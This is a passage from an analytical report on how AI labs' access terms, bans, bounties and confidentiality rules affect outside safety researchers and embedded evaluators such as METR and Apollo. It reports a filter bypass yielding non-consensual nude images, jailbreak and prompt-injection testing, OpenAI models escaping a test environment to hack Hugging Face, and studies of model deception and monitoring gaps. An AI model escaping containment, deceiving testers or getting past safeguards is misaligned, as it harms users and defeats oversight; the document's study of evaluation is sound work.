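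OpenAI and Meta gave researchers special access, and Anthropic had a small programme. Such programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. The authors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get access. If so, researchers have a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it never threatens anyone.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI responded to its criticism by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", the Knight First Amendment Institute reported. But OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask which research its usage policy exempted.

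### How good the evidence of fear is

Longpre and coauthors based their account of researchers' fears on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Some researchers wait for others to try a kind of test first, which fits Penney's theory that chilling effects are mainly conformity. Others show their findings only to close contacts, or study milder subjects, such as a model's text instead of its images when the images would be more disturbing. The paper doesn't count how many researchers did these things, so it's unclear whether the problem affects a handful of them or most of the field.

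The paper acknowledges that its sample consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research and left out those who had been deterred. That omission would make fear look rarer than it is. However, the paper's 23 authors were also campaigning for a safe harbor, and one of them, the artist Reid Southen, had repeatedly lost accounts. People with that experience may notice fear more readily and have more friends who are afraid.

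Three later publications repeat the claim without adding much evidence, so they and the original paper are essentially one body of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, quotes a sentence about companies "implicitly threatening to ban" independent researchers. That sentence comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Bommasani, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre had all worked on the original paper. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) is a summary by six of the original authors.

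However, the 2024 paper also cites dozens of published attacks on AI models, many of them on closed models such as GPT-4, and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Signing a group letter is much safer than publishing a critical test alone, but the letter shows that many researchers were willing to criticise the labs' policies under their own names.

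Researchers' choice of models might reveal fear they don't admit to. A lot of early safety testing used Meta's open-weight Llama 2, partly because testers had no account to lose. If fear influenced their choice, researchers should have used open-weight models more often for tests on dangerous subjects than for harmless tests. A fair comparison would leave out attacks that need access to a model's internal workings, since researchers can only carry those out on open-weight models.

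*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an independent study. It draws on interviews with 22 people who create or use collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. One, a doctoral student in the United States, said OpenAI had banned their lab from its API for breaking the usage terms, because the work involved generating and evaluating harmful content. A ban on a whole lab can hurt colleagues who had no part in the test, which gives a student an extra reason to be careful.

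One person in 22 can't be taken as an estimate of how often this happens, because the interviewers were studying how people build and judge their datasets, not fear of AI companies. They also recruited people with prominent public work, so they wouldn't have found anyone who had given up before publishing. Of the 16 people they invited from industry, three agreed to talk, compared with 19 of the other 60. Company confidentiality rules or a lack of time might explain that difference.

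The interviews also show that researchers can depend on a lab whose model they aren't testing. Many use one language model to judge whether another's answers are harmful, because there are too many answers for people to read. A researcher could therefore attack an open-weight model on a university computer, send its answers to OpenAI for grading, and lose access to OpenAI's models because of the text in those answers.

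Longpre and more than 30 colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept a much wider range of reports, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one lab may protect its users but leave other companies' users exposed. The paper didn't measure how many researchers keep flaws secret.

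### Researchers and artists who lost accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. Some of those researchers may have feared further trouble, though people have other reasons to keep a suspension private.

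Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Read literally, this could apply to an artist who deliberately makes a copy to prove that the system can produce one, but Southen published his findings anyway.

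Tim Boucher, who works in online safety, did stop. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, he reports that an unnamed major image generator would reliably produce nude images of people without their consent. An innocent prompt such as "beach party" could get past its filters, and a user could then ask for variations. The company had no bug bounty or private channel for reporting such problems, so Boucher published his findings.

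Nothing happened to Boucher for two weeks. Then a journalist reproduced the fault and wrote about it, and the company immediately suspended Boucher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. The timing suggests that the company was reacting to the press coverage. But it may have learned of his tests only from the article, and he knew they might have broken its terms. A second journalist later found that the fault was still there.

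Boucher gave up further tests mainly because he feared legal trouble after learning that opening a second account might violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. He wrote that he wouldn't have published his results if he had known of this risk, and that he was now "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any platform. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, but he was writing to support a request to change the law, so he had a reason to stress how much it deterred him.

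Boucher may also have overestimated the legal risk. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a DMCA exemption for research on generative AI. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. If Boucher was mistaken about the risk, good legal advice might have helped him more than a more lenient company would have.

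OpenAI argued in 2024 that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to produce evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company. OpenAI might respond differently to a university team that wasn't suing it, but the university's lawyers might still hesitate to approve a similar test.

### What the frontier labs promise now

In May 2026, Anthropic updated the rules of its main bug bounty, which pays people for reporting faults. The bounty covers Anthropic's software and infrastructure but not jailbreaks, harmful answers or false statements by the model. Anthropic asks people to report those by email, and it runs separate bounties for weaknesses in the filters that screen Claude's conversations. It promises not to take legal action over research that follows the rules, but only if the researcher acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues had objected to very similar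 wording two years earlier. The rules still don't promise to leave a researcher's account open.

The same policy asks researchers not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until Anthropic has confirmed it in writing. A researcher who publishes without that confirmation risks losing the safe harbor. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but like OpenAI, it sets no date after which they may publish. Longpre and colleagues had suggested that researchers should usually be free to publish after 90 days.

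Anthropic has improved in one respect. The 2024 comparison found no appeals process, but suspended researchers can now appeal, although most appeals fail.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems. It pays, for example, for showing that hidden text can hijack someone's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers have to apply to join, which cover subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if there is a specific fix. A study showing that ChatGPT gives worse medical advice to poorer patients would fit these rules badly, because the harm is spread across many answers and there may be no single fix.

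Leaving jailbreaks out of a bounty means that OpenAI won't pay for them, but it doesn't ban them. More importantly, OpenAI's 2025 customer agreement forbade bypassing safeguards, so it is unclear whether researchers can rely on the 2024 safe harbor. A careful university would want a written answer on this before approving the work.

Google's policy is similar. When it launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks and harmful content and told people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Labs have some reason to exclude jailbreaks, since paying for every one would be expensive and would attract thousands of trivial reports. But the exclusion leaves researchers with the least protection for the tests that look most like misuse.

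Labs prefer to choose their testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network of outside testers whom OpenAI vets and selects. OpenAI may give them as little as five to ten hours of work a year. HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for many companies, has drafted an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it exempt good-faith research from their terms.

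*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. It added questions about bug bounties, procedures for reporting flaws and legal action against researchers, but dropped earlier ones about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and hear appeals. The dropped questions matter most to a researcher who has just lost an account.

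### Facebook, CrowdTangle and X

Social media researchers have had similar disputes for longer, and with higher stakes. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and the information about why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of this targeting information.

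Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad archive and other data. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official then publicly told Facebook that the order allowed it to make exceptions for good-faith research.

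The FTC's letter considerably weakened Facebook's explanation. Edelson believed the company wanted to silence work that drew attention to its problems. But Facebook had objected to the extension ten months before it acted, so it may just have been enforcing a rule it could have waived. The researchers kept speaking out, and Edelson testified to Congress the following month.

AlgorithmWatch, a small German nonprofit, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that it was breaking the terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, though Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. The volunteers could still have supplied data, and the group ended the project only because it didn't think it could afford to fight such a large company in court.

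CrowdTangle is a clearer example of researchers losing access to data. Facebook bought the tool in 2016, and it let researchers and journalists see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists used it to publish embarrassing lists of the most popular political posts. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, closed it in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

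Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which included some data that CrowdTangle had lacked. Researchers had to apply through the University of Michigan, and most journalists didn't qualify. Meta may have closed CrowdTangle because people used it to produce embarrassing findings, but the closure affected all its users, including those who had never criticised the company. Losing access could stop researchers from studying Facebook even if they weren't afraid of anything.

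X, formerly Twitter, sued a critic and also cut off free data access for academics, who could once collect up to 10 million posts a month. In 2023 it ended that access and set the price of its large data packages at $42,000 a month or more. A year of data at that price costs at least $504,000, which is more than many research grants. X's terms later added a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects beyond a daily limit, so a researcher who gathers data without permission could also face a large bill.

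In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had accused it of failing to remove hate speech. X objected to how the group had obtained data and blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed the dismissal.

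The ruling is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything in the record of AI labs, because a judge examined X's claims and concluded that X was retaliating. It may reassure other critics somewhat, but the Center needed lawyers for eight months to win this initial ruling, and it won partly under a California law against lawsuits that target speech. A researcher somewhere without such a law might have to defend a similar case for much longer.

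### A survey of researchers who studied X

In September 2023, at Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and nonprofit researchers about their work on X. They reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to other platforms and 47 were continuing. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

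A survey counted 104 studies of X that had been disrupted, and Reuters attributed the disruption to X's limits on access. Longpre and colleagues cite an Ars Technica article whose headline instead claims that more than 100 researchers stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue. Even researchers who feared a lawsuit could have cancelled projects simply because the data now cost $42,000 a month, so the count doesn't show how many studies that fear stopped.

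The timing could help separate these explanations. X announced the end of free access to its API in February 2023 and sued the Center in July, so the lawsuit can't explain why a project was cancelled in April. Researchers could also compare projects that needed the API with projects that relied on posts donated by volunteers. The new prices would hurt the first group much more, while the lawsuit might frighten researchers in both.

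The survey's respondents were not a random sample. The Coalition campaigns for researchers' access to data, and people whose projects had collapsed had more reason to respond than people still working normally. The true share of disrupted projects may therefore have been well below the survey's 69 percent (104 of 151). On the other hand, people who were very afraid of X might not have wanted to describe their research to anyone.

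### Why AI models are easier to study than platforms

Anyone with a credit card can query most AI models. A test with 10,000 prompts would cost $100 if each prompt and answer took 1,000 tokens and the lab charged an average of $10 per million tokens. If the lab bans the researcher, someone at another university can repeat the work the same afternoon, as the second journalist did after Boucher lost his account. But if a social media platform cuts off its data, researchers may have no other source for it.

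When many groups can test an AI model, the public depends less on any one researcher's courage. Suppose 50 groups can test a model and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular fault within a year. At least one is almost certain to find it. Even if fear independently stops each group with a probability of 80 percent, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 87 percent. If only three groups have a social media platform's data, the same fear reduces the chance of discovery from 49 percent to about 12 percent.

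That calculation is too optimistic if researchers copy each other's caution. If all 50 groups are waiting for someone else to test a sensitive subject first, having so many of them doesn't help. Far fewer groups may also be willing to run tests that could break the law, such as checking whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children.

A cheap API account doesn't always show what ordinary users see. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, notes that the public version may remember earlier conversations or have extra safety filters. Testing the public version thoroughly means sending thousands of messages through a website that tries to block automated visitors and whose terms may forbid them. A lab can also secretly change what a researcher gets, as Anthropic briefly did with its hidden limits on Fable 5.

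AI companies also have some kinds of control that social media platforms lack. Many social media posts are public, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot's answers. Outsiders can measure how a model responds to 10,000 questions about self-harm written as if by teenagers, but they can't see how often real teenagers ask or what the model tells them. According to Wan and colleagues, AI companies disclose less about the use and impact of their models than about most other subjects.

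Only the lab has complete data on questions like these, just as only Facebook and X have complete data on their own platforms. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their chatbot conversations, as the Ad Observatory did with Facebook ads. A lab that disliked the results could object on privacy grounds, because the conversations might mention people who never agreed to take part.

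## Evaluators and early testers who need a lab's permission

Researchers with ordinary accounts can test a model only after its release, and only in the form that the lab sells. Invited evaluators can sometimes watch a model during training or see what it does inside the company, but they need the lab's permission, and no other lab can offer a substitute for that access. If dependence on labs weakens criticism, the effect should be most likely to appear among these evaluators.

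### How an invited evaluation works

The lab chooses whom to invite, and the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment and includes extracts from the company's contracts. Some evaluators run their own tests on a model before release. Others review the lab's methods, as METR did before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI also asks experts in subjects such as biology to try a model on realistic tasks and fill in a survey.

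The lab then decides what the evaluator can see. OpenAI has given some testers early versions of a model, access to versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Time matters as much as access. Some outside testers have had more than 20 working days with a model before release, others less than a week, and others none. A team with four days can't redesign a test that went wrong. It may also underestimate what the model can do, because getting the best out of a model takes practice. A lab can therefore get a milder report by sending the model late, even if it never edits the report.

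OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but an evaluator may still hope to be invited to test the next model.

Finally, the evaluator sends OpenAI a draft. Under one of the published extracts, evaluators could use their results in non-commercial research only if OpenAI approved the publication in writing. It also treated anything they discovered with an unreleased model as confidential, so OpenAI could keep a finding secret for as long as it kept the model unreleased. A more generous extract ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempted research results from the public version of a model. Under those terms, an evaluator could repeat a test after release and publish the result if the fault was still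 there.

OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is reasonable. The lab may know, for example, that a tester used a faulty copy of the model. But the extracts don't limit OpenAI to those grounds for refusing approval, and one also makes the agreement's terms confidential. Suppose a lab commissions ten reviews and three are unfavourable. If it can block those three and forbid the evaluators to mention it, readers see seven favourable reviews and have no reason to suspect that others exist. If the evaluators may disclose that they were blocked, readers at least know that something is missing, though not what it is.

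### FrontierMath, GPT-5 and reviewers with early access

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians hadn't known it was involved.

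Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing their partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, and no one has shown that it broke this promise.

The contract kept OpenAI's funding secret for a while, but the funding did not stop Epoch from later publishing a result that was awkward for OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, lower than OpenAI's score from December. This didn't prove that the earlier score was false, because the released model was a different version and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December.

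METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it had examined. The report disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. Readers could not tell whether the approval process had changed anything. It makes sense for lawyers to check a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why the communications staff needed a veto, since their job is to look after the company's image.

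Labs also give early access to bloggers, developers and video makers, usually without asking for a formal evaluation. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a popular newsletter, tells readers when he has had early access and that he takes no money from the labs. Simon Willison disclosed that he had used GPT-5 for two weeks before its release. The developer Theo Browne, who had also tested GPT-5 early, praised it extravagantly at launch. Within days he posted a second video retracting much of his praise, because the released model had worked less well for him than the one he had tested.

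Browne's second video is evidence that early access didn't keep him silent. But a lab gets most of the benefit of a favourable review on launch day, when interest is highest and few other people have used the model. Labs also have no obligation to give reviewers early access, so they can punish a harsh reviewer by leaving them off the next list.

### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A lab's safety also depends on its own procedures, such as whether it monitors every model it runs internally. Apollo therefore wanted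 evaluators to have the same access as employees. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in this recommendation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be free to publish their main findings without company edits, and OpenAI said much the same a few days later. Both companies also joined a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent evaluators.

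Anthropic's first partner in embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

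Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could easily survive without Anthropic's fees. But a harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets that test as a company, but the consultants who sell Claude might not.

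OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on September 22. They include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a weakness that hackers could exploit, but less clearly justified for a finding that a safety team is too small, since nobody can exploit that.

On October 13, Reuters reported that both labs had pushed for a lot of control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the ideas under discussion, which included having lab staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two labs at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator entirely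 dependent on one lab at a time.

According to these sources, both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts. Anthropic said the report didn't fit all its work. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. Reuters also saw a contract that, by Stan's account, let evaluators publish even confidential details without the labs' consent, so the terms evidently varied.

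Anthropic's answer described the company too favorably. It had already worked with METR for a year, but it could still have blocked a METR review published a week later, or redacted any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes to wording and method after hearing its comments, but didn't change any conclusion. Perhaps Anthropic was describing how it behaved and not what its contracts allowed, but an evaluator writing a draft has to consider both.

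### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as colleagues. It gave up its veto, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers about the cuts and whether it thinks they were justified.

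OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on November 16. Apollo Research sent six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

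Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

The table compares four of the agreements.

| Evaluator and lab | Who pays | Who selects | What the lab can cut | Use of staff conversations | Disclosing cuts |
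|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has traditionally refused payment from labs | Anthropic chose METR | Material in preset categories, with no veto | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Allowed, and METR may say whether a cut was justified |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture | Anthropic reviews and approves reports by new firms | Evaluators can speak directly to staff | No settled standard in September |
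| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer pay to all assessors | OpenAI chose Apollo | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Allowed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each embedded person | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI's general rules probably apply | Allowed if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

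OpenAI's rule on conversations could matter more than its redaction right. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish the kind of tip that embedded evaluators are there to hear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists employee discussions and attestation among its protocols for the whole programme, so the rule probably isn't limited to Apollo.

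OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may speak to freely. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with a complaint about a manager would probably not approach Apollo under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

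Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce's access is "not comparable to" that of employees. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. For example, if that model deceived its testers in 4 percent of trials and a released model did so in 1 percent, the public would see only the 1 percent. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

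The right to explain these conditions is a real improvement on the contracts OpenAI published a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work essential. Transluce will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can treat a favourable report more sceptically if OpenAI withheld something important. But Transluce and OpenAI also intend to arrange a deeper assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce may well be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its first report.

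### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

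On October 8 the three published a four-page letter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied communicating improperly with METR or being the source of an article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that talk about the dismissals made current staff afraid to speak. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or greatly reducing outside auditors' access.

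Each of them gave a separate account of the reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

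OpenAI denied retaliation. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI calling the investigation "thorough". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It also praised the three for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas.

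The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may be unable to give details without revealing those secrets or risking a lawsuit. But Korbak's job required him to share sensitive information with METR, so it matters a great deal which rule he broke and whether he could have known about it. OpenAI hasn't published that information. Wang's account doesn't involve METR, which makes a single motive for all three dismissals less likely.

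The letter's predictions were partly wrong, since OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise inside the company, and in November METR was among the four assessors announced. The assessors did get narrower access than Altman had promised. OpenAI may have narrowed it because of the dismissals, but both labs were already seeking tight control over evaluators because they feared losing trade secrets.

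Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage OpenAI's staff from talking to evaluators. An engineer who has heard that a colleague was fired over how he talked to METR, but doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. A precise public account of the violations would reassure staff who didn't intend to do the same thing. If OpenAI can't publish one, it could at least give its staff written rules on what they may tell each evaluator.

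### Unfavourable findings and later access

METR is the best test case for whether evaluators soften their reports to keep their access, because it has worked repeatedly with the same labs and published the results. Some of its findings were unwelcome to those labs.

| Date in 2026 | METR's finding | Later access to the same lab |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | Further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
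| May 8 | Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research | Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, then employee-like access |
| October 22 | New vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Embedded assessment announced on November 16 |
| November 5 | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Too early to tell |

The May review is the strongest evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disagreed: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic responded by planning changes to its report. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could check whether METR had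 retreated under pressure or responded to new material. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access that either lab has announced.

The November finding was also uncomfortable for Anthropic. The company's August risk report covered the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A crossed threshold raises the question of whether the lab has followed its own rules, so this finding is more damaging than a list of software vulnerabilities, which a lab may be glad to receive because it can fix them.

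METR has some protection that other evaluators lack. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the labs' money. It is also the best-known evaluator, and a lab that dropped it after a critical report would probably get bad press. A new evaluator with five staff and one client has neither advantage, so METR's experience is weak evidence of how a lab would treat it. METR's record also leaves out groups that labs never invited and anything its own staff decided not to write.

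Redactions have affected METR's reports more visibly than any loss of access has. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they contained.

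Under the terms METR describes, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the post, though its October announcement had suggested it could redact only a few narrow categories. METR may have begun the assessment under other terms, or the categories may turn out to be broad in practice. In either case, readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to NPR, the report still raised concern about how close labs are to having AI build its own successors, and some people called for new regulation.

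Deeper access can therefore make a report harder to check. METR's staff relied only on an internal risk report for the review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and Anthropic cut nothing. METR saw far more confidential material for the later assessment, but Anthropic cut most of the best evidence. The later assessment was probably better informed, but an outside expert would have found it harder to check METR's conclusions. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing what the lab publishes with what it withholds. METR (2025) did this kind of comparison for an earlier Anthropic report, using redacted and unredacted drafts that the company shared.

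METR has also made concessions to get several labs to take part in the same study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could withdraw at any point and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not seek their approval. A company that disliked the direction of the study could have threatened to withdraw while METR was still collecting evidence, though METR doesn't report that any did.

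A lab could test whether evaluators hold back criticism when they want more work from it, using a small version of an experiment that economists have run on auditors in India. It could give the same 500 transcripts of a model's behaviour to two equally qualified teams, one hoping for another contract and the other with access guaranteed for three years. If the second team reported more serious problems, and independent experts confirmed them, the first team had probably held back.

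## Testimony from app developers, online sellers and cloud customers

Competition authorities have questioned businesses that depend on Apple, Amazon and Microsoft much more thoroughly than anyone has questioned the customers of AI labs. A developer needs Apple's approval to sell an iPhone app, a merchant can lose most of its sales if Amazon hides its products, and a cloud customer may need months to move to another provider. These suppliers often compete with their customers. The testimony gives some idea of what AI labs' customers might tell an investigator who promised not to name them. But many of the witnesses wanted the government to restrain their suppliers, so they had a reason to describe those suppliers as frightening.

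### What businesses told Congress

In June 2019 the US House Judiciary Committee began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its antitrust subcommittee's report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, drew on testimony from 38 witnesses, nearly 1.3 million documents, and interviews with more than 240 people, including former employees of the companies and business users of their platforms. Google supplied 1.1 million of the documents, but Apple supplied only 2,246.

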